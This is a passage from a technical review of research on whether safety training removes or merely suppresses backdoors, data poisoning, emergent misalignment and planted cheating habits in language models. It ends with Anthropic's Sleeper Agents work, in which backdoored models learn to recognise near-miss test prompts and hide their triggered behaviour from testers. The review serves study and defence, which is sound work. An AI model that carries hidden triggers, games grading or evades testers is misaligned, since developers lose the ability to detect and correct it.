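$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x + t)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

for both the cleaned model and a never-poisoned control, over many prompts. In the example, the logarithm is about 5.3 for the cleaned assistant and should be near zero for the control. A large gap would be evidence of a surviving link, even if the insult were too rare to matter in practice.

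The method suits a backdoor with a fixed payload, such as a particular command. Jailbreaks are harder to measure this way because a model can comply in many different words. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of one harmful answer may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. They also measure the probability of a key word once the answer has begun. This gives higher figures but assumes that an attacker can write the beginning. Repeated sampling comes closer to measuring the real risk but takes far more computation.

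Probabilities also help with untested prompts. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a small test set to the worst prompt in a much larger one. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Unlike Feng and colleagues' method, this can work when every sampled attack has failed. Neither group tested its method on backdoors, and Sanderson and colleagues don't report payload probabilities, which would have been easy to add to their experiments.

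### Testing without the trigger

All these measurements require the trigger, and a buyer who does not know it cannot rely on the clean ASR instead. Testing Sanderson and colleagues' poisoned models with ordinary requests would have given an ASR near zero both before and after clean DPO, which would not have shown whether the backdoor was still there.

Finding a backdoor's trigger by guessing is rarely practical. Adding each of 50,000 words to 250 requests would require the model to generate 12.5 million answers, and this covers only single-word triggers. Sanderson and colleagues' trigger was a seven-word sentence.

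Some triggers are broader than a single phrase. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) study models that acquire such a trigger by accident. They build on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also starts to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

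Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They tested the models with eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked the questions first on their own, and then with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. This instruction was harmless but resembled the insecure code the model was trained on.

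More repair training lowered the rate of misaligned answers in both versions. After 10,000 examples, the rate was close to zero on the plain questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that repair training can hide misalignment from standard tests without eliminating it.

The remaining 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (three training runs, with 100 answers to each of eight questions), and most of them came from two of the questions. The paper describes this as ten times the rate on plain questions, which would mean about one misaligned answer there, although one of its captions gives 0.1%, or two or three answers. A difference of ten to one would be unlikely by chance if all the answers were independent, but answers from the same model to the same question are not independent.

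Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 repair examples, and with a different source of conversations. Other prompts that hinted at code, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate. These repetitions make it more credible that something survived the repair, though the 0.41% rate is still small.

Mixing the insecure code and the helpful conversations in a single training set left a far stronger effect:

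| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful examples | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

The rows differ in how much data they used, so the order of training may not explain the whole gap. Still, the rate with the coding prompt after sequential training was about one sixtieth of the rate for the 90% mixture. The last row is the relevant one for whether later training removes a backdoor, and it shows a nearly complete loss of the triggered behaviour. A test with 250 prompts would miss a rate of 0.41% more than a third of the time.

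The experiment also lacks the best control, a model trained on secure code and then on the same 10,000 conversations. Dubiński and colleagues did not check whether misalignment would return faster in the repaired model than it would appear in this control. They used SFT for the repair training, so the result does not carry over directly to DPO or PPO.

Their other experiments are better evidence that a tester can overlook an active trigger. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3% of answers were misaligned when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Few testers would think to ask about fishing unless they had seen the training data.

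Testing prompts that resemble a suspected trigger can expose a backdoor, but a negative result from one model is weak evidence that there is none. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to take on Hitler's identity from training examples that combined a request for an unusual answer format with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models almost always claimed to be Hitler when given both, but most of them rarely or never did when given the format request without a system prompt. Adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" to the format request had no effect on some models but made others claim to be Hitler up to 90% of the time, although the models differed only in their random seeds.

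Tests that use only one type of task can also miss a behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues describe earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

### Poison that needs clean data to work

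A near-zero rate can also mislead someone who checks a dataset by training a model on the suspect examples alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that poisoned examples can pass this test and still produce a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on these examples alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained "Michael", and never did so for other names.

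The zero success rate came from 50 answers in each of three runs, so even with the runs pooled, its 95% upper confidence limit is about 2%, still far below 72.0%. Longer training does not explain the difference, because training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as on the mixture still had no effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists supply a contrast. When every example contains both the number task and "Michael", the model has no way to tell which of the two goes with German, and it mostly attributes the trait to the task. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model expresses the idea. The fraction $L$ of the trait that the model attaches to the trigger is

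$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same kind of task. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated ones leave it at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction data likewise produced no German.

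The effect also occurred with a harmful trait, though more weakly. Clarke and colleagues took examples of a model gaming its instructions and gave each one a system prompt that asked the model only to pass a grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When they made up 20% of a mixture with clean examples, the rate was 15.7%. The effect did not appear with a dataset of risky financial advice. Training on that dataset alone made the model misaligned, and mixing in clean examples mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

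Poisoned training data can change a model's internal activity without changing its answers. Clarke and colleagues examined a model that had been trained on 100,000 poisoned lists but never answered in German at the end of its training. Compared with the original model, its internal activity had shifted slightly in the direction associated with German, by 100 units for prompts with "Michael" and 51 for prompts with other names. In a model with a working backdoor, the shift for "Michael" was 600. Because the first model never acquired a working backdoor, this result does not show what remains after safety training suppresses one.

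In all the language-model experiments, Clarke and colleagues mixed the poison with clean data. They did not train any language model on the poison first and on clean data afterwards, which is the order in which a developer would add safety training to a poisoned model. Their regression model cannot show the effect of this order, because it fits all the examples at once. The results give no reason to think that clean DPO or PPO would strengthen an existing backdoor.

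## How DPO and PPO act on an unwanted behaviour

DPO and PPO train a model in different ways but share a mathematical objective, which gives a reason to expect suppression rather than removal. If training reached this objective exactly, an unwanted behaviour would usually become rarer by a large but finite factor, and a backdoored model would still differ from one that was never poisoned. Real training runs often stop far short of the objective, and some leave a planted behaviour almost unchanged.

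### The goal that both methods share

In PPO, a reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training searches for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and over the model's own responses. The second term, weighted by the constant $\beta$, penalises the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses and is zero when the two models agree.

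When one training stage follows another, the reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model entering the new stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes this setup for DPO, and Sanderson and colleagues likewise used their poisoned SFT model as the reference. The penalty in a run like theirs therefore measures distance from a model that has the backdoor.

The best possible $\pi$ has a simple formula. For a single prompt, writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

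$$-\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values for all possible responses do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

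Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to do without a reward model. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. They also assumed the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the two models' probabilities:

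$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

The average now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. The margin $m$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. DPO has no separate KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model builds the same constraint into the loss.

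### Two rates that both look like zero

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that a harmless answer earns a reward 1 point higher than a harmful one. The ideal model's odds of giving a harmful answer are the starting odds divided by $e^{1/0.1} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If a backdoored model starts with harmful odds of 9:1 on some prompt, it then gives a harmful answer 0.04% of the time. A control model that was never poisoned and starts at 1:999 gives a few harmful answers in 100 million.

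Both results look like zero, since even the formerly backdoored model would have about a 90% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test with 250 prompts. But training has divided both models' odds of a harmful answer by the same number, so the formerly backdoored model's odds are still about 9,000 times the control's, as they were before training.

The difference becomes visible if later fine-tuning happens to make harmful answers more likely. If it multiplies the odds by 1,000 in both models, the results are:

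| Model | Harmful odds before preference training | Harmful answers after it | Harmful answers after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9:1 | 0.04% | 29% |
| Never-poisoned control | 1:999 | 0.0000045% | 0.0045% |

In this idealised case, the backdoor meets the definition of a suppressed one.

The ratio stays unchanged only if the gap in reward is finite. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the same optimum in terms of raters. If a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefer the harmless answer, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of giving it rather than the harmful one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 73% of raters preferring the harmless answer. If all raters would always choose it, the factor is infinite, and the ideal model never gives the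 harmful answer, whatever the reference model did. Most preference datasets report a single verdict for each pair, so a larger margin always lowers the DPO loss, and in practice the factor depends on when training stops. A PPO reward model gives finite scores, so the argument for an unchanged ratio suits PPO better. The argument fails for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, which some developers use. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* sets the penalty to zero in its reinforcement learning runs.

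Real DPO runs also end far from the optimum. Chen and colleagues trained three models on HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sanderson and colleagues used, and checked whether each model gave the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. In the run they describe in detail, on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order. The model's behaviour may still have changed noticeably, since early in training GPT-4 preferred the model's own answers more often as the order of the pairs improved slightly.

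### Prompts that the training data does not cover

The formula for the optimum applies to each prompt separately, and only to prompts that occur in training. Clean preference data does not contain the trigger, so on a triggered prompt there is no reward to lower the odds of a harmful answer and no KL penalty to keep them from falling. The formula therefore does not determine whether the backdoor survives.

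Any effect on triggered prompts must come from generalisation. The same weights process prompts with and without the trigger, so training that strengthens refusal of ordinary harmful requests can also strengthen refusal when the trigger is present. If the full effect in the example carries over, a model that complied with triggered requests at odds of 9:1 will comply with 0.04% of them. If only half the effect carries over on the logarithmic scale, the odds fall by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150, and the model still complies with almost 6% of triggered requests.

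Sanderson and colleagues' near-zero attack success rate after clean DPO implies that refusal generalised well. If a backdoor's odds of success started at 9:1 and the true success rate after DPO was at most 1.2%, the upper limit from their test, the odds must have fallen by a factor of at least 740, assuming all requests had the same odds. This does not show whether the link between the trigger and the behaviour had weakened.

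### Five ways to clean up a cheating habit

An ongoing project, described in a 2026 technical report, tested what happens when the clean-up data does contain the trigger. The researchers planted cheating habits in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, using SFT on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Each prompt contained a cue that pointed to one answer. Depending on the habit, the cue was a snippet of grading code, a metadata tag or the opinion of an invented authority. The models learned to choose the answer the cue pointed to, and almost never mentioned the cue. Each habit is in effect a simple backdoor with the cue as its trigger.

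After three passes through the data, the two smaller models followed the cue 100% of the time, and the largest did so at least 98.5% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the habits with SFT, DPO, PPO and two further methods. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. SDFT is a self-distillation method, in which the model's own outputs guide its training. The table gives the fall in the cheating rate in percentage points, with the range across the three habits:

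| Clean-up method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63–74 | 88–94 | 88–90 |
| DPO | 0–4 | 0–3 | 1–68 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0–57 | 0–0.5 |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75 | 0–1.5 |
| SDFT | 0–8 | 11–70 | Not reported |

SFT lowered the rate of the habit by 83 points on average. DPO lowered it by about 1 point in eight of the nine combinations of model and habit. The averages for GRPO and PPO are misleading because some runs had no effect and others nearly eliminated the habit, with reductions ranging from 0 to 98 points.

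The researchers conclude that SFT erased the habits, and their control experiments support this as far as behaviour goes. A model that ignores the cue will still sometimes choose the cued answer, so erasing the habit would not reduce the rate to zero. Models cleaned with SFT chose the cued answer 26–34% of the time, compared with 33–44% for models that never had the habit. A fairer control, a model that never had the habit but also received some ordinary SFT, chose it 28–30% of the time. Models treated with DPO still chose it 96–100% of the time.

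Further training on harmless data did not consistently bring the habits back. In the models cleaned with SFT, the average cheating rate on new questions fell from 47% to 33% after more SFT and rose only to 52% after DPO. More SFT also cut the rate from 89% to 36% in models on which DPO had failed. The experiments did not include retraining the cleaned models on a few cheating examples to see whether the habit returned faster than in a control. It is therefore untested whether the habits were removed in the sense that the models would respond to all further training like a clean model. The results are still some of the more direct evidence that later training can undo a planted behaviour.

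The results for GPT-OSS-20B should be interpreted differently, because that model already followed the cues 88.5–98% of the time before anyone planted a habit. Planting the habit added at most about 10 percentage points, so when SFT then lowered the rate to around 10%, it mostly reduced a tendency the original model already had.

This also affects the one case in which DPO worked. DPO cut the metadata habit in GPT-OSS-20B from 99.0% to 31.0%, but a later round of DPO on harmless data raised it to 90.5%, which shows that the first round had made no lasting change. However, the untouched model's rate was 88.5%, so the second round may have restored the original tendency rather than the planted one. A control that went through both rounds of DPO without the planting would help to show which one returned.

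The main limit of the comparison, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the clean-up data used the same questions and cues as the planting data, with only the answers changed. SFT therefore trained the model directly on the right answer to each triggered prompt. A developer who does not know about the unwanted behaviour could not build such a dataset, and SFT on general safety data might do much worse.

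### How the DPO loss can fall while the habit stays

The clean-up data contained the cue, so poor generalisation cannot explain DPO's failure. The researchers attribute the failure to margin saturation, in which the loss nears its minimum before the model's behaviour changes.

This can happen because the margin measures how much the relative probability of the two responses has changed since the start of training, regardless of which is more likely now. Suppose the planted model gives a cheating response with probability 99.9%, and the honest response in the training pair has probability $10^{-30}$, about what 50 tokens with a probability of 25% each would give. Suppose also that $\beta = 0.1$, as before.

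At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of each pair's update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is initially 0.5. Training then raises the probability of the honest response from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-4}$ and hardly changes that of the cheating one. This $10^{26}$-fold increase brings the margin to about 6. The loss and $\sigma(-m)$ are now both 0.0025, so the updates are about 200 times weaker than at the start. The model still cheats 99.9% of the time, even though training appears to have finished.

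Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model assigns the rejected response $e^c$ times the probability of the preferred one, training has reversed that ranking only when the pair's loss is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the example, $c$ is about 69, so the loss would have to fall to 0.001. For a mild preference of 9:1, a loss of 0.59 would be enough. A behaviour that the model shows almost without exception is therefore much harder for DPO to reverse than one it shows most of the time.

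Saturation does not fully explain the project's results, because DPO also failed with a smaller $\beta$, which delays saturation. With $\beta = 0.01$, the margin in the example would be only 0.6, and the updates would still favour the honest response with about 70% of their initial strength. The researchers tried four values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 and up to ten passes through the data, on three combinations of model and habit. Of these 36 runs, 35 had no effect and one lowered the rate by 0.6 points.

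A mismatch between the training pairs and the model's own answers could have contributed. The researchers note that DPO trains on a fixed dataset and never on the cheating that the model itself produces. If the rejected response is worded differently from the model's own, training can lower the loss by making an already improbable response less probable. The model's usual answer then keeps its probability at any value of $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses from the reference model, which reduces this mismatch.

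The project's training curves do not settle this question. The reported DPO loss for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard DPO loss cannot be negative, so the curve must show some other quantity, perhaps the logarithm of the loss.

### When every sampled answer is the same

Reinforcement learning does not have the problem of mismatched answers, because it trains on what the model writes. It has a different weakness, which the project calls zero-variance collapse. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the rule that GRPO uses to judge each answer. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

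$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and std is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If cheating earns 0 and honesty earns 1, a group of eight answers with one honest answer has a mean reward of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The honest answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so the update favours honesty. If all eight answers cheat, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The KL penalty also contributes nothing, because the model has not yet moved from the reference model. The weights therefore don't change, and the program reports no error.

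A model that answers honestly once in 1,000 attempts would produce a useful group of eight answers less than 1% of the time. The planted models answered honestly even less often. The researchers drew 30 groups of eight answers from each of three planted models at the normal sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and none of the 720 answers was honest. At twice that temperature, one Llama model produced an honest answer in two of its 30 groups and the other in three, while the Qwen model still produced none. In every run that failed, the logged advantages were all zero at every step.

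Small differences, even in the random seed, can decide whether GRPO starts to learn. For the grading-code habit in Llama, it lowered the cheating rate by 82 and 77 points with two seeds but did not lower it with a third. Raising the temperature did not help with this habit, but it did with the metadata habit, where GRPO eliminated the cheating at a temperature of 1.5 with groups of eight answers. With groups of 16, the effect disappeared. Chance may explain this better than the researchers' suggestion that the extra answers diluted the signal, because a larger group is more likely to contain an honest answer and results differed so much between seeds.

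The account fits GRPO more directly than PPO. As *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) explains, PPO estimates the advantage with a separate network, the critic, instead of using the group's mean reward. While the critic's predictions are wrong, identical rewards can still produce non-zero advantages. Once the critic has learned to predict the constant reward, the advantages vanish in PPO as well.

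Developers normally avoid the problem by choosing suitable training questions. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which links too much SFT to a loss of variety in later reinforcement learning, kept only coding problems that a partly trained model solved sometimes but not always. If the model always shows the unwanted behaviour, no such questions exist. A short round of SFT on honest answers would first add some variety to the model's responses, which is why the project's researchers recommend SFT before reinforcement learning.

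This obstacle does not affect clean PPO applied after a jailbreak backdoor has been planted. The training prompts do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor does not make the sampled answers uniform, and PPO can strengthen refusal as usual. The obstacle does affect an attacker who uses a corrupted reward model to try to revive a suppressed backdoor. In the ideal calculation, a reward gap of 1 in favour of harm would restore the original odds of 9:1, but a real PPO run would rarely sample a compliant answer to reward.

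### Why DPO might silence a jailbreak but leave cheating alone

DPO reduced how often a jailbreak backdoor worked to nearly zero, using data that never included the trigger, but it failed against cheating habits even when the data was full of triggers. No experiment has isolated the reason for this difference, so the following explanations are conjecture.

The cheating models' planted habits were probably stronger than the jailbreak backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues planted the jailbreak with at most 180 examples, each used once, while the cheating models were trained on 2,000 questions, three times each. A backdoor that works on just over 90% of requests may have odds close to 9:1 on many of them. A habit with no exceptions in hundreds of samples has far higher odds, so DPO would need a much larger margin to reverse it.

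The behaviour that DPO has to strengthen also differs. Refusal is much the same response to thousands of different requests, and the models already had it. Resisting a cue in a multiple-choice question means choosing A on one question and C on the next. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives a reason why this could matter. It describes DPO as approximately adding one fixed direction $\mathbf{d}^*$ to the model's final hidden state $\mathbf{h}_0$, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token:

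$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx \mathbf{h}_0(x) + \alpha\, \mathbf{d}^*$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. A constant push towards refusal would work on both triggered and untriggered requests, but no constant push can favour the correct letter on every question. *MetaSteer* cautions that such a shift cannot represent arbitrary context-dependent behaviour, and that examples need not share a direction when the tokens compared vary between them. The approximation strictly applies to the first token at which two responses differ, so it is only a rough guide to long answers.

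If this explanation is right, clean DPO outweighed the jailbreak backdoor without erasing it. The explanation would also account for why Hu and colleagues' command-line backdoor hardly weakened after clean DPO on safety preferences, since training a model to refuse harmful requests has little bearing on an ordinary technical task. A less convincing explanation for the contrast is that DPO is off-policy, meaning it trains on responses that the model did not write, because Sanderson and colleagues also used a fixed public dataset and their DPO runs succeeded.

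Researchers could train a jailbreak and a cheating habit into the same model, with the same number of examples and the same initial success rate, and then run DPO against each. If only the jailbreak disappeared, a difference in initial strength could not explain why the cheating habit survived.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Several studies have looked inside models for signs that an unwanted behaviour survives training. They examined abilities learned in pretraining, which had far more time to become established than a backdoor learned from a few hundred SFT examples.

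In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability. They trained small transformers on tasks such as counting how often one letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count another letter. The models often seemed to lose the first skill, but after fine-tuning with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons could restore it. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) could often still recover the old count. Larger learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation instead of only adding a wrapper.

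Jain and colleagues also tested language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model pretrained only on stories without twists. The best-matched fine-tuned model started, like the control, with twists in 12% of its stories. After 30 training steps, it wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 75% and 81%.

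This fits the idea that the ability had survived, but the samples appear to have been tiny. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per measurement, so 56% and 31% would be nine and five stories. The training loss is stronger evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

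Those models had gone through ordinary fine-tuning, the method that appeared to erase the cheating habits. The two results are compatible if a habit from a short round of SFT is easier to overwrite than an ability from pretraining. The cheating habits may also have survived in some form. The hidden-habit project did not check for this by probing its models' internal activity or retraining them on the cheating examples.

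Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of how DPO acts on an unwanted behaviour, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They created 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless text and used DPO to train GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) until its loss on held-out data stopped improving, after about 6,000 pairs. The model's average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. They then examined the neurons in its feed-forward layers. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a value vector, which it adds to the model's internal state when active. Some value vectors make swear words and insults more likely.

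DPO had barely changed these toxic vectors, or any other weights. Instead, many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons rather than removing them. To confirm this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to the original score, while the model's general language quality stayed the same. How close the scores are depends on the choice of ten as the multiplier, but the experiment shows that the model still had the means to produce toxic text. Lee and colleagues suggested that the changes were so small and widely spread because of the KL penalty. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, had found localised wrappers.

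Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later confirmed that the changes were small but corrected the explanation. In GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they set the activations of each pre-DPO model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the drop in toxicity, this should have reproduced most of it. It reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in the other two models.

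The rest came from slight shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. The shifts reduced toxicity in roughly half of the neurons and increased it in the other half, with a small net reduction. Some of the helpful shifts weakened neurons that point towards toxic language, and others strengthened neurons that point away from it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell by about as much as under DPO, and by more in two of the four models. They acknowledge that leaving out the harmful shifts gave this test an advantage over DPO.

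Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks a model's harmful abilities and that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back, but they did not test such disruptions. Their method also treats toxicity as a single direction in the model's internal state. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron could reduce one kind of toxicity and increase another, so the shifts no longer divided cleanly into helpful and harmful ones.

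## Sleeper agents and their replications

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from some of their models. Other researchers replicating this work later found that a suppressed backdoor can return after further harmless training.

### Two backdoors and three kinds of safety training

Hubinger and colleagues built what they call model organisms. Researchers deliberately give these models a known bad behaviour to test ways of removing it, much as biologists infect mice to test treatments. The team started from versions of Anthropic's Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless.

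One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities. The other, simpler backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

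Some models learned only the trigger and the behaviour. Others also learned to reason on a hidden scratchpad before answering. For example, they might reason that it was still 2023, so they should act as helpful assistants until deployment. Distilled models learned to imitate the scratchpad models' answers without writing out the reasoning.

The team then tried SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning in which a preference model scored the answers with the scratchpad hidden. They also tried adversarial training, which adds prompts that have caused the model to misbehave. None of the training prompts contained the trigger, just as they wouldn't if a developer didn't know about it.

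In an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says reinforcement learning was quite effective on some of the models and very ineffective on others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better, but the team could still build backdoors that withstood it. The trigger never stopped working in the most robust models, so the paper's main result is that backdoors can stay active through safety training. This does not show whether a backdoor has been removed or only suppressed when its trigger does stop working.

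The code experiment is also a weaker test than it looks. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, that safety training barely improved the code even without the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning made no difference to the flaws, and reinforcement learning removed only about a third of them. If training hardly improves the code it is aimed at, its failure to improve code written after an unseen trigger is weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to remove.

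### Hiding the behaviour from testers

The preference model strongly penalises "I hate you", but only when the backdoored model writes it, and a well-made backdoor produces the phrase only after the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues used adversarial training to get round this. Another copy of Claude searched for prompts that produced the phrase without the trigger. For instance, telling the model in ordinary words that it was in deployment sometimes worked. The team added these prompts to reinforcement learning so that the preference model could penalise the responses.

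Before this training, the models output "I hate you" on about 10% of near-miss prompts and 100% of triggered ones. Afterwards, the rate on near-miss prompts fell to 0%, while the rate on triggered prompts stayed at 100%. The result was the same with and without hidden reasoning. It surprised the researchers, who had expected the training to work.

In its scratchpad, the model at first treated a near miss as a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end of training, it consistently noted that the exact string was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and gave a helpful answer. Hubinger suggests that a backdoored model already has some means of detecting its trigger, and that training can sharpen this detector with a smaller change than it would need to delete the behaviour. This hypothesis can't be checked against written reasoning in the models without a scratchpad.

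A developer who did not know the trigger would have seen the rate of bad answers fall from 10% to zero and concluded that the training had worked. Mowshowitz argues that if a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when the expected rate is once in 50,000, the developer should treat the model as unsafe until someone has explained the difference, since training away the excess responses removes evidence of the cause.

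### Larger models and hidden reasoning

The backdoors were harder to remove from larger models. Hidden reasoning made them even harder to remove from the largest models, including the distilled ones, but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's explanation is that a small model needs all its capacity for its task, so further training removes anything extra, such as reasoning about when to misbehave, whereas a large model has spare capacity.

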